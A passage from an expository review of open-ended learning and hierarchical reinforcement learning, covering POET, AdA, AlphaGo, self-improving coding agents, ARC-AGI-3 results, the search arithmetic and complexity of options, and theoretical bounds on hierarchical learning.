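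They changed the algorithm and the terrain together, so we can't tell from the comparison which one prolonged the growth. But in a separate test on the old terrain, the new measure of novelty produced only the same range of courses as before, which suggests that the new terrain was responsible. They think even the enhanced version should eventually stop, because a two-legged walker can physically cross only so many landscapes.

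POET accumulated a population of courses and walkers, but each walker was a specialist with a network of fixed size and had no options or other explicit abstractions. POET therefore shows that new problems can drive improvement, but not that they drive an agent to build new abstractions on top of earlier ones.

### AdA and a world of 25 billion tasks

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) tested a much larger supply of problems on a single general agent, AdA (short for Adaptive Agent). Bauer, Baumli and colleagues built AdA at DeepMind and trained it in XLand 2.0, a simulated three-dimensional world. Each task there combines a landscape with a game, which has a goal and rules about what happens when objects meet. For instance, a yellow sphere and a black cube that come close together might vanish and leave a purple cube. Some rules are hidden, so the agent has to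 experiment.

The system can express more than 10⁴⁰ tasks. The researchers sampled a pool of 25 billion, made of 50,000 landscapes and 500,000 games. Most tasks in such a pool are too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything at a given moment, so they tried two ways of choosing:

- **Comparison with doing nothing.** They ran AdA and a dummy that never moved on each sampled task, and kept the task only if the two sets of scores suggested that AdA had something to learn.
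- **Prioritised level replay.** They estimated AdA's regret on each task, meaning the gap between its score and the best possible score. AdA trained on an archive of the tasks with the highest estimates, and a newly sampled task could displace the lowest one in the archive.

Both methods did far better than picking tasks at random, and prioritised level replay did best. The chosen tasks also became more complex as training went on, although neither method selected tasks for complexity. As AdA improved, the range of tasks it could usefully learn from shifted.

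After training, AdA could work out unfamiliar tasks within minutes, using only its memory of earlier attempts, with no further change to its network. It typically tried different combinations of objects until it found the solution or reached a dead end. Once it had found a solution, it repeated it more efficiently. Extra attempts improved its score on more than 80% of the test tasks. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players. In a version trained for teamwork, pairs of agents learned to divide the labour.

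People solved some tasks that AdA did not, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another. That situation is extremely rare in XLand, so AdA had very little practice at it even after 25 billion tasks.

Hughes and colleagues, several of whom worked on AdA, estimate that its novelty plateaus after about a month of training. They attribute the plateau to limits in the richness of the tasks and the size of the network, and think that with ten times the computation AdA would almost certainly have stopped being open-ended. Their evidence is indirect and comes from Bauer and colleagues, who found that AdA did better with a pool of 25 billion tasks than with 200 million, and that the larger of two networks gained more from the bigger pool. They also found that simple tasks could limit the benefit of a larger network. These comparisons show that richer tasks and a bigger network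 raise AdA's scores, but not how much longer either would have kept it producing new behaviour.

### AlphaGo and endless novelty in one game

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, improved by playing against itself. Although the rules stayed the same, each improvement gave it a stronger opponent and thus a new problem, so its progress only appears to contradict the claim that improvement eventually stops in a fixed setting.

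Hughes and colleagues count the sequence of policies AlphaGo produced in training as open-ended for human observers. AlphaGo found winning moves that professionals would rarely have considered. Its play is learnable, since people who study its games do better against it. Yet it kept finding new strategies that beat even people who had learned from its earlier ones.

A fixed set of rules can keep supplying new problems for a very long time when another learner is part of the setting. But all of AlphaGo's discoveries were about Go. Hughes and colleagues point out that the rules keep the search manageable, and that people can follow the results largely because they invented the game. Self-play of this kind cannot by itself lead to science that combines ideas from several fields. The supply of problems is also finite, because Go has a finite number of positions and therefore a best way to play,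 though learners may be far from finding it.

AlphaGo had depth in one narrow domain, and POET and AdA had variety within worlds that people had designed. Lasting and general growth seems to need a source of problems that is both deep and broad.

### Language models as judges of what is interesting

Breadth has a drawback, because most possible problems are not worth solving. Someone could ask the robot to visit the tiles of its building in any of an enormous number of orders, and hardly any of these errands would teach it anything useful. POET uses score limits and AdA uses estimates of regret to find tasks of the right difficulty, but some of those tasks may still be pointless.

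Hughes and colleagues propose to fill the gap with foundation models, which are large models, such as language models, trained on broad collections of data. These models have learned from much of what people have written about what matters and what is worth trying next. They could therefore propose variations on existing tasks and programs and choose which ones to pursue. Hughes and colleagues call a model that makes this choice a proxy observer, because it stands in for the human the system is supposed to surprise.

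*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes OMNI and OMNI-EPIC as systems that use language models to steer towards what people find interesting. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, uses a language model to set its next task. Hughes and colleagues see only early evidence that such guidance works.

Hughes and colleagues say that a language model trained on a fixed set of data is not open-ended, because an observer could eventually learn everything the data contains. A frozen model used as a judge seems to have a related weakness. It may recognise what people have found interesting so far but miss a discovery that would change their minds. A judge in 1900 who had read all of physics might well have rejected quantum mechanics. Hughes and colleagues want models to work with an outside source of evidence, much as scientists test their hypotheses by experiment. The model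 would then only need to judge what is worth trying, since the experimental results would determine what to keep.

### Programs that rewrite programs

Computer code is a natural place to try this because a computer can often check whether a program works. The most direct attempt at unbounded self-improvement is the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change would help. Such proofs are practically impossible to find, so the Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests instead.

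Their system starts with a single coding agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The chosen agent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature for itself, and writes it into its own code. The system then tests the modified agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. Weak agents stay in the archive too, because a later improvement may build on them.

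After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, up from 20% at the start. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves tools for viewing and replacing specific lines of a file, and had learned to make several attempts at a task and have a language model pick the best.

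Two comparison runs help show whether improvements compound. In one, the original agent made all the modifications, so improvements in coding could not help produce further improvements, and gains tapered off quickly. In the other, the system kept no archive and always modified the latest working agent, so one bad change made later progress harder. The full system beat both. This is better evidence of compounding than anything OaK has so far, because agents that had improved themselves were better at producing further improvements.

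The improvements were also fairly general. An agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent scored 59.5%, against 19% for the starting agent with the same model.

A better model added almost ten points without any further rounds of self-modification, which suggests that the underlying model limits the Darwin Gödel Machine, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The system cannot retrain that model or change the procedure for choosing parents, and people chose the benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the system would keep improving in a longer run. Their experiment lasted 80 rounds, which took about two weeks on SWE-bench, and was too short to settle the question. They suggest letting the tasks evolve alongside the agents in future, which would bring in POET's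 main idea.

The experiment also provides little evidence about judging what is interesting. The archive accepted any agent that still worked, and test scores guided the search. The language model's judgment of what was interesting affected only an agent's choice of its next feature.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, applies a similar kind of search to algorithms and mathematics. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and the better programs become the starting points for more changes. Its best-known result is a method of multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the standard method derived from Strassen's 1969 work. The method was new to mathematicians, so the system was not just repeating its training data. But people supply each problem and its evaluator, and success is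 measured differently for each problem, so the results together can't show whether improvement is continuing or levelling off.

Later systems loosen some of the restrictions on the Darwin Gödel Machine, but none of them adds a new source of problems. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes two of these systems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by how productive its whole line of descendants is, since an agent with a middling score may have excellent descendants. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while it works on a task. A third system, Hyperagents, makes the procedure for self-modification editable too. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* credits Hyperagents with gains in several domains and calls it fully open-ended, but a system could improve in many domains and then stop improving in all of them.

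### Is a big world supply enough?

Sutton would probably answer that nobody needs to manufacture problems, because an OaK agent in the real world would always find more features to turn into subtasks. On this view, POET and AdA ran out of new problems because people built their worlds.

Part of this fits with research on open-endedness. Soros and Stanley also treat other individuals as the source of new opportunities, and AlphaGo shows how much a learner can improve by playing against one opponent that keeps improving. Both sides want agents to set their own problems, but they disagree about whether a big world is enough by itself to sustain growth.

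The main objection to this view is that an endless supply of problems is useless to an agent that cannot learn from them. The courses that directly trained walkers failed were all available from the start, but the walkers froze in front of them. AdA had billions of tasks available, but it learned far less when it took them at random. A big world contains problems of every difficulty, but not in a helpful order. Sutton's example of the baby and its toys does not account for this either, since adults usually choose toys that suit the baby's age.

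OaK's ranking of features by usefulness could do the job of POET's filter only if it favoured subtasks that the agent can almost solve already, and nobody has shown that it would. Reaching the roof of the hospital, for example, might be extremely useful to the robot but far too difficult for it to practise.

The size of an environment can also be a poor guide to how many new problems it gives an agent. XLand can express more than 10⁴⁰ tasks, but AdA's novelty still levelled off in about a month because the tasks recombine a limited stock of objects and rules. A hospital is far richer than XLand, but a robot that only delivers parcels there may need to learn very little about it.

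Sutton's strongest example is life on Earth, which has kept producing new forms for billions of years in a single world that nobody designed. Life did this through vast populations of organisms that kept changing the world for one another. OaK describes a single agent, which would need other agents to keep changing its world.

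## The view that explicit abstractions are rarely what makes agents improve

POET's walkers and AdA improved a great deal without options. Sceptics about explicit abstraction think this is typical. They think agents improve because they gather better experience and train capable networks on it, and that separate options, subtasks and option models rarely add much. Jake Beck and Alex Goldie took roughly this position when they criticised OaK on TalkRL.

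### What primitive actions can already do

The sceptical case starts from the fact that options cannot raise the best performance an agent could achieve in a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning. In such a process, the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. The robot's four-room building is an example, because the robot is just as likely to slip whichever way it came.

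Write V\*(s) for the highest value that any behaviour can achieve from state s. An agent that knew V\* could act perfectly by choosing, in every state, the primitive action a that maximises

r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V\*(s′).

Here r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of arriving in state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The formula has no term for options. If the robot is halfway through "go to the east door", the floor and the charger are the same as if it had reached the tile by accident, so its best next move is also the same. A flat agent can therefore match any hierarchical agent in principle.

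An agent that can choose only among options may even be unable to produce the best behaviour. In an example from Klissarov and colleagues, a ready-made skill for opening doors fails on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle. They compare primitive actions to assembly language, which gives a programmer the finest control. Someone with unlimited time and only one program to write might choose it, but most programmers use higher-level languages and accept slower programs because they can write them sooner.

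The result assumes that the agent sees the whole state, and it doesn't guarantee that an agent of limited size could store the best policy. Sutton's hospital robot can't see the whole state or store the best policy, so the result doesn't refute OaK. But it means that anyone who credits options with an improvement needs to explain how the options made learning or planning easier.

### Why hierarchical agents beat flat ones

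By 2019 several hierarchical methods could solve simulated robot tasks on which flat agents made almost no progress. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, set out to find the reason. They used a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, whose primitive actions are torques at its joints, and gave it four tasks:

- AntMaze: walk to the end of a U-shaped corridor.
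- AntPush: push a block out of the way to reach a target.
- AntBlock: push a small block to a target.
- AntBlockMaze: push a small block to a target in a maze.

Each hierarchical agent had an upper policy, which issued an instruction every ten steps, and one or more lower policies, which turned the instruction into torques. In HIRO, a method Nachum had helped develop, the instruction was a target position, and the lower policy earned reward for getting close to it. A variant of HIRO also learned from failed attempts by treating the positions it reached as if they had been the targets. The third method was closer to the options of 1999. Its upper policy picked one of five lower policies, all of which learned from the task reward.

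Over 10 million training steps, the hierarchical methods did well and the flat agents barely progressed. Nachum and colleagues considered five possible reasons:

1. Longer steps make learning easier. If an episode lasts 500 steps, the upper policy makes only 50 decisions, so a reward at the end affects its early decisions sooner.
2. Longer steps make exploration wider, because the agent keeps going in one direction for a while.
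3. Meaningful actions make learning easier. The value of moving to a certain spot should be easier to predict than the value of a set of torques.
4. Meaningful actions make exploration better. A random destination takes the robot somewhere, while random torques mostly make it twitch.
5. Separate networks for the two levels make learning easier.

A little arithmetic shows why the second reason is plausible. Suppose a robot in a long corridor moves one tile left or right at random on each step. After 100 steps, it will typically be about 10 tiles (√100) from where it began. If it instead keeps each randomly chosen direction for ten steps, it will typically end up about 32 tiles away (10 × √10).

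Nachum and colleagues first modified HIRO to use separate intervals for training the upper policy and for gathering experience. The training interval made little consistent difference above one step, but a one-step interval seriously hurt performance on AntMaze and AntPush. Longer intervals for gathering experience tended to help on three of the tasks and had no effect on AntMaze. HIRO often made real progress even when it issued a new instruction at every step, so longer intervals couldn't explain the whole gap.

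Next they trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside HIRO. The shadow chose torques directly, but 30% of its training data came from HIRO's experience and the rest from its own. Provided it learned from multi-step rewards, the shadow was competitive with HIRO on three tasks and only slightly worse on AntMaze. It should have fallen behind if HIRO succeeded because meaningful actions are easier to learn about.

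Multi-step rewards are a simple change to the usual learning rule. Let Q(s, a) be the agent's estimate of the value of taking action a in state s. Normally the agent corrects this estimate using one reward and its estimate for the next state. With three-step rewards, which worked best for the shadow, it moves the estimate towards

r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + γQ(s₃, a₃),

where s₃ is the state three steps later and a₃ is the action its policy would take there. Each correction then carries information about reward back by three steps instead of one. A flat agent that had multi-step rewards but none of HIRO's experience still got almost nowhere, which left exploration as the likeliest explanation.

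The researchers then tried two methods of getting the same exploration without a hierarchy. Explore & Exploit trains two flat agents, one to earn the task's reward and the other to reach randomly chosen positions. At regular intervals, the program gives control to the reward-seeking agent with probability 0.8 or to the exploring agent with probability 0.2, and both learn from all the experience. Switching Ensemble trains five flat agents on the task's reward and picks one at random to act during each interval.

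Both methods performed about as well as the hierarchical agents, except that Explore & Exploit did worse on AntBlockMaze and Switching Ensemble did worse on AntPush. Leaving one agent in control for several steps was almost always better than switching at every step. Nachum and colleagues also merged the separate networks into one network with several outputs. Performance dropped consistently, with the largest drops for HIRO and Explore & Exploit.

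Nachum and colleagues conclude that hierarchy helped on these tasks mostly by improving exploration. They cite Jong, Hester and Stone (2008), who found something similar in gridworlds. There, options helped exploration only when the researchers designed them using a lot of prior knowledge of the task. Most of the other gains came from experience replay, or learning repeatedly from stored experience, which a flat agent could use just as well.

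The 2019 experiments separate the explanations convincingly, but the flat methods were not entirely free of abstraction. The researchers gave both HIRO and Explore & Exploit x and y coordinates to use as goals. These omit everything about the robot's joints, so they are an excellent state abstraction for navigation. A policy for reaching a position is also much like an option. Explore & Exploit has no upper policy choosing positions, and its reward-seeking agent can do the task alone. The result therefore counts more against keeping a hierarchy in the trained agent than against using abstractions to gather experience. Switching Ensemble is better evidence for the sceptics because it had no positions to aim for and still did well on three of the four tasks.

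### Abstractions inside the weights

Today the sceptical view relies mainly on large networks trained end to end, in which a single training process adjusts every weight from raw input to final action. No designer marks off part of the network as an option or a subtask.

Sceptics can accept that such a network forms abstractions. In Abel's hallway, the robot's sideways position has no effect on the best action. A network trained to find the exit might learn to respond the same way to every sideways position, and would then have a state abstraction that nobody had defined. A network with memory might also form something like an option. If one part of its memory became active when the robot set off for a door, stayed active on the way, and switched off on arrival, that part would largely function as an option's policy and stopping rule.

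This is a hypothesis about what happens inside the network, and good performance alone can't confirm it. The network might instead have learned thousands of narrow habits, each suited to one kind of situation. To tell the difference, researchers would have to find the supposed "go to the door" signal, change it, and check whether the robot headed for a different door. Nachum and colleagues' final experiment also gives some reason for caution, since separate networks learned better than a merged one. But their networks were small by current standards, and larger ones may not need the separation.

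If the hypothesis is right, abstractions could build on one another without the agent having explicit options that an observer could count. Early training might produce simple features inside the network, and later training might combine them into more useful ones. Sutton would then be right that abstractions build on one another but wrong that this requires explicit subtasks and options.

### Unfamiliar games

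Recent language models have become very good at learning unfamiliar games, which seems to support the sceptics. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of puzzle games designed to be unlike existing ones. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action, including undo, but isn't told the rules or what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels require the player to combine ideas learned earlier. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so trying everything at random scores very low.

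The best AI systems scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model under two different harnesses, the programs that connect a model to the games. Under the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed the conversation when it grew too long.

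OpenAI had reported the problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games. The company has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra also show a large gap in the same direction.

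Comparing scores from different harnesses can exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people, including TNW's own reporters, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that Sol had scored under the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% under that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

Astra had the same weights under both harnesses, so they cannot explain the gap. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% under the Provider Adapter, far above its best Standard score. The information it could carry from one move to the next evidently mattered a great deal. But we can't inspect the hidden reasoning, so we can't tell whether it contained general rules, half-finished plans or just a fuller record of events. The gap is evidence that memory helps, but only possibly that explicit abstractions do.

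Astra's visible notes do contain explicit abstractions. ARC Prize found that Astra invented a shorthand for each game's objects, rules and plans. In one game, it recorded the lengths of several mechanisms and listed, in order, which to extend or retract. The shorthand left out most of the 4,096 cells and kept what mattered for the next moves.

In a separate harness called PRO-LONG, where Astra could also run code, it wrote its own tools. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. A fourth program checked its predictions against what happened. Smaller models can work this way too. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* went to an entry from Tufa Labs in which a small open-source language model plays each game by writing and running Python.

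Astra learned new games quickly, though nobody gave it a set of options for them or told it which subtasks to pose. This partly supports the sceptical view, since it shows that an agent can learn a new game quickly without a system like OaK built around it. But Astra also wrote down its own abstractions, including programs it could call again, and these may have helped it improve. ARC Prize did not test a version of Astra that kept its memory but couldn't write general rules, so we don't know how much the rules contributed.

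Agno, a company that makes software for agents, reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash's score rose from 37.33 to 96.42 when it received notes that GPT-5.6 had written about the same public games. The two models have different weights, so any knowledge that passed between them must have been in the text. But notes on the same games may simply contain the solutions, and the figures come from a vendor promoting its own system.

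The scores also don't show when Astra learned its abstractions. Under the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. Blind trial and error is very unlikely to achieve that, so Astra was probably using some general understanding of how such games work. It might have formed this understanding during play or acquired much of it in training.

The second possibility is serious because *ARC-AGI-3* argues that training had probably covered the tasks in the two earlier ARC benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3, for instance, used the right colour for each number in its reasoning, although nobody had told it which number stood for which colour. Developers can also generate millions of similar tasks and train a model on the successful solutions. The ARC-AGI-3 games are meant to be harder to prepare for, but a high score alone cannot show how much a model was prepared.

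ARC-AGI-3 provides even less evidence about long-term growth. Its designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. This makes the benchmark harder to prepare for, but it also leaves few chances to reuse a skill from one game in the next. Later levels within a game do reward players for combining earlier ideas, but most games take people only a few minutes.

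### What one task cannot show

Supporters of options can accept most of Nachum and colleagues' findings and still reject the sceptical conclusion, because exploration is one of the main purposes of options. Klissarov and colleagues note that options let an agent aim for subgoals easier to reach than the final goal, commit to a course of action, and search among whole behaviours instead of single moves. On the Ant tasks, better exploration made the difference between success and almost no progress.

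Sceptics can reply that the flat methods explored about as well and were simpler. But the main ideas in those methods came from hierarchical agents, and Explore & Exploit relied on coordinates the researchers had chosen. Where nobody knows which features make good goals, the agent would have to discover them itself, which brings back much of the problem of option discovery.

The study also left out planning. All its agents were model-free, meaning that they learned directly from experience without predicting where an action or option would lead. Sutton's case for options depends on planning with option models, so the experiment could not have detected any benefit from that. Still, the direct evidence for such a benefit in Sutton and colleagues' work comes from small gridworlds with hand-picked features, so it remains an open question whether planning would have helped the Ant agents.

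Reuse may matter even more, but each agent in the study learned only one task. Suppose an option takes 10,000 steps to learn and saves 2,000 steps on every task that uses it. It would be a net loss after one task, but after ten it would have saved 20,000 steps, twice as many as it took to learn. Nachum and colleagues acknowledge that hierarchy might help agents transfer skills between tasks, which they did not test.

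### Three questions that divide the views

The disagreement between Sutton, researchers in open-endedness and the sceptics comes down largely to three factual questions.

1. Do options pay for themselves? OaK needs the savings from options to exceed the cost of learning them and choosing among them. The Ant experiments suggest that flat agents can sometimes get the same benefit more cheaply, while theorems on hierarchical learning identify conditions under which options do save effort.

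2. Do abstractions stack? A thousand unrelated options would make a long list without making the next useful one any easier to find. Sutton expects each round to make the next easier, while researchers in open-endedness expect the process to stall unless new problems keep arriving. Sceptics could accept that abstractions stack inside a network's weights and still deny that explicit options are necessary.

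3. Do agents reuse what they build? A skill that an agent never uses again can't repay its cost on later tasks. Researchers can check this directly in skill libraries by recording which stored skills an agent retrieves and whether removing them makes it worse at new tasks.

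## When options save effort and when they cost more than they save

An option can shorten the route to a solution, but it also gives the agent one more choice to consider at every decision. Whether options save effort overall depends first on which effect is larger. These effects are easiest to compare in a blind search, which tries every possible sequence of choices.

### The arithmetic of search

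Suppose a robot has 4 primitive actions and the only solution to its task is 12 steps long. A blind search has 4¹², or about 16.8 million, sequences to try. If the robot also has 4 options that each cover 4 useful steps, 3 of them in a row can solve the task. The robot then has 8 choices at each decision but needs only 3 decisions, which leaves 8³, or 512, sequences. If the 4 options are useless, the solution still takes 12 decisions, and the search grows to 8¹², or about 68.7 billion, sequences.

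The two effects cancel at eight decisions, because 8⁸ equals 4¹², so the four options save effort only if they shorten the solution to seven decisions or fewer. A larger library must shorten it further. With 64 choices, the solution must take at most three decisions, and with 4,096 choices, a single option must solve the whole task. In general, with b primitive actions and n choices in total, each decision must cover more than log n / log b steps on average.

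That requirement grows slowly. Even with a million choices, each decision has to cover only about ten steps, and an agent that builds options out of earlier options could lengthen them much faster than that. But long options tend to be specialised. In a hospital, "go to the door" helps with almost any errand, while "take the blood samples from ward 6 to the laboratory" helps with one and makes the search longer on all the others.

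Most planners waste less effort than a blind search. Value iteration considers every choice once per state in each sweep, so going from 4 choices to 8 roughly doubles the work of a sweep. Four useless options would double the planning work instead of multiplying it by 4,096. Four useful options would save work only if they more than halved the number of sweeps.

### Knowledge that slows an agent down

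Steven Minton met a similar trade-off in the 1980s with PRODIGY, a planning program that learned rules from the problems it solved. A rule might tell the program to ignore a certain move in a certain kind of situation, which saved it from searching everything that followed. But the program first had to check whether it was in that kind of situation. As the rules multiplied, the checking could take longer than the search it replaced. Researchers call this the utility problem. Minton valued each rule as follows:

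utility = (average saving × how often the rule applies) − average cost of checking it

Suppose a rule saves 200 milliseconds when it applies, applies at one decision in a hundred, and takes 5 milliseconds to check at each decision. It saves an average of 2 milliseconds per decision, less than the 5 spent checking it, so the program runs faster without it. The rule has negative utility even though it may be correct and occasionally very helpful.

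Options can slow learning as well as planning. Jong, Hester and Stone showed this experimentally in 2008, and Klissarov and colleagues cite their work as a warning that options poorly suited to the environment can lead to very poor exploration. Suppose the robot has four moves and two options for going to doorways, and picks among the six at random. A third of its decisions are options, but if each option takes six steps, the robot spends three-quarters of its time following them. It will find a charger in a doorway quickly, but it may take longer than a flat agent to find one in the middle of the room.

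### How hard it is to choose the best options

Ideally, an agent would keep only the options that pay. Jinnai, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time*, asked how hard it is to pick them. They studied point options, which start in one particular state and end in another, and measured planning time by the number of sweeps value iteration needs before every state's value is nearly correct. They posed the problem in two ways:

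- Given a limit on the number of sweeps, find the smallest set of options that meets it.
- Given a limit on the number of options, find the set that needs the fewest sweeps.

Both problems are NP-hard, even when actions have no random effects. A method that could solve an NP-hard problem in time that grows only as a polynomial in the problem's size could also be used to solve a vast class of other problems in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

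The proof turns the classic set-cover problem into a planning problem. A hospital with five wards and two lifts can illustrate this. Lift A serves wards 1, 2 and 3, and lift B serves wards 3, 4 and 5. Each lift leads to its own corridor, and each corridor leads to the charger. Every ward is three moves from the charger, so value iteration needs three sweeps to value the wards correctly. With an option that goes from lift A straight to the charger, wards 1, 2 and 3 have the right values after two sweeps. To finish the whole hospital in two sweeps, we need options from a group of lifts that together serve every ward. Finding the smallest such group is the set-cover problem. The answer here is obviously both lifts, but it is harder to find with hundreds of lifts serving overlapping groups of wards.

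Jinnai and colleagues show that it is hard to guarantee even a set of options somewhat larger than the smallest one. When actions have no random effects, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set smaller than roughly log n times the minimum size, where n is the size of the problem, unless every problem in NP has an efficient solution. Their algorithm A-MOMI achieves this factor. When actions do have random effects, the best factor an efficient algorithm can guarantee is close to n, under a slightly stronger assumption. Keeping every candidate option already achieves a factor of n, so in the worst case no efficient algorithm does much better than that. The same result holds without random effects if the agent must choose from a given list of options, as it would when pruning its own library.

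The second problem, which fixes the number of options at k, is easier to approximate. A second algorithm, A-MIMO, comes within a factor of about log\* k of the fewest sweeps when actions have no random effects. Here log\* k is the number of times we must take the base-2 logarithm, starting from k, before the result is 1 or less. It grows so slowly that it is only 4 for 65,536 options.

Neither algorithm would help an agent with a single task, because both take more computation than solving the task directly. Value iteration can solve the task in polynomial time, so finding the best options can be much harder than the problem they are meant to speed up. The algorithms also produce options that all end at the task's goal, so the options are of little use if the goal moves. Jinnai and colleagues prove that choosing options for a distribution of tasks is NP-hard too.

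Another of their results shows a problem with judging options one at a time. In a small example with six states, the best single option starts in one state and the best pair of options starts in two others, so an agent that first adopted the best single option could never reach the best pair by adding a second. In some problems, adding options one by one brings no improvement, even though a good set exists. OaK is supposed to rank its features by usefulness, and it could miss such combinations unless its measure of usefulness accounted for them.

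However, NP-hardness describes the worst case, and the hard cases in the proof are encoded puzzles. Ordinary buildings may be easier because they have doorways that many routes pass through. On a four-room grid of 11 × 11 squares, Jinnai and colleagues found the best sets of up to four options by trying every possibility. The best options started near the bottlenecks, which are the states that lie on the most shortest paths, and options that started at the bottlenecks did almost as well. An agent can find bottlenecks efficiently, and many discovery algorithms look for them. The theorems therefore do not show that agents will fail to find good options in practice. But a small grid is weak evidence about an environment as large as a hospital, and nobody has shown that large natural problems are usually this easy.

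### When a problem repeats itself

Options have better prospects when a large problem contains many copies of a few small ones. Wen, Precup and colleagues (2020), in *On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much an agent can gain from such repetition. They divide the states into parts, such as the rooms of a building, and describe the division with three numbers:

- M is the largest number of states in any part, including the states just outside it where the agent can exit.
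- K is the number of different kinds of part. Two rooms are of the same kind if their states match one to one, with the same rewards and the same probabilities of moving between them.
- |E| is the total number of exit states.

The division helps when M × K is much smaller than the number of states |S| and there are few exits. Their example is a robot that collects rubbish in a building with many similar floors and many similar rooms on each floor.

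They first consider learning. The agent uses posterior sampling: before each episode it draws one plausible model of the world from its current beliefs, plans the best policy for that model, follows the policy, and updates its beliefs. The measure of success is regret, the total reward the agent misses over T episodes compared with an agent that knew the best policy from the start. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the guarantees are:

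without known repetition: regret ≤ H^(3/2) · |S| · √(|A|T)

with known repetition: regret ≤ H^(3/2) · M · √(K|A|T)

H is the expected length of an episode and |A| is the number of actions. The only change is that M√K replaces |S|.

Suppose a hospital has 100 rooms of 48 tiles each, in three layouts, and each room opens onto two tiles outside it. Then |S| is 4,800, M is 50 and K is 3, so M√K is about 87. The guaranteed regret is about 55 times smaller for an agent that knows the layouts repeat than for one that doesn't. Average regret per episode shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, so the second agent would need about 3,000 times as many episodes for an equally good guarantee.

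This gain comes from knowing that what the agent learns in one room is true of every room like it, so the same bound holds if the agent plans with ordinary value iteration over primitive actions instead of options. Sceptics could fairly call that knowledge a state abstraction, and a large network might learn it without anyone defining an option.

Options do matter in the result on planning. For each kind of room, the planner tries several assumptions about how valuable each exit is, and computes the best option under each assumption. It then plans only over exits, using the option models. If X is the largest number of options for any kind of room, the costs are proportional to:

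flat planning: |S|² · |A| · M

planning with options: X · (K · M² · |A| + |E|²) · M

In the example hospital, with 4 actions, 200 exit states and two options per kind of room, planning without options takes more than 600 times as much work as planning with them.

If the robot's choices determine exactly which door it leaves by, one option per door is enough and the plan is optimal. On a slippery floor, the robot may leave by a door it wasn't heading for, so the best way to cross the room depends on the value of every door. If the planner tried ten possible values for each door, it would need 100 options for a room with two doors and a million for a room with six. Wen and colleagues prove that the planner's loss is at most the number of exits, |E|, times the error from using a limited set of options, so the method works best in rooms with few exits.

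All of this assumes that someone tells the agent how to divide the world and which parts are alike. In *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification*, Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) leave more for the agent to learn. They give it the rooms and the subtasks, but it learns its options and its high-level policy at the same time. This is difficult because every change to an option also changes what happens when the high-level policy selects it. They give two conditions under which learning still succeeds. Roughly, an option that is nearly optimal for its own subtask must also end in nearly the same places as the optimal option, and collect nearly the same reward for the main task.

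In goal-reaching tasks with sparse rewards, the upper limit on the number of episodes needed is then lower than for a comparable flat algorithm by a factor equal to the number of high-level states. If each room in a 100-room hospital is one high-level state, the limit is 100 times lower. But this compares only upper limits, and the flat algorithm, which is a simple one, might need fewer episodes than its limit. The agent also learns the best policy that the hierarchy allows, which is usually not the best policy overall.

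In some specially constructed tasks, a learner with a hierarchy does better than even the best possible flat learner. *Provable Hierarchy-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a family of tasks in which the regret of a learner without the hierarchy grows at least in proportion to 2^(W/2), where W measures the size of the task. This factor is about 1,000 when W is 20 and about a million when W is 40. A learner with the right hierarchy avoids this growth because it only has to plan at steps 0 and W + 1.

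An agent that faces a series of tasks can spread the effort of learning options over all of them. In *PAC-inspired Option Discovery in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, Brunskill and Li (2014) gave the first formal analysis of how options affect sample complexity, roughly the amount of experience an agent needs before it acts well. They bounded how much experience an agent can save by carrying options from task to task, and used the analysis to design an option-discovery algorithm intended to minimise total experience over the agent's lifetime.

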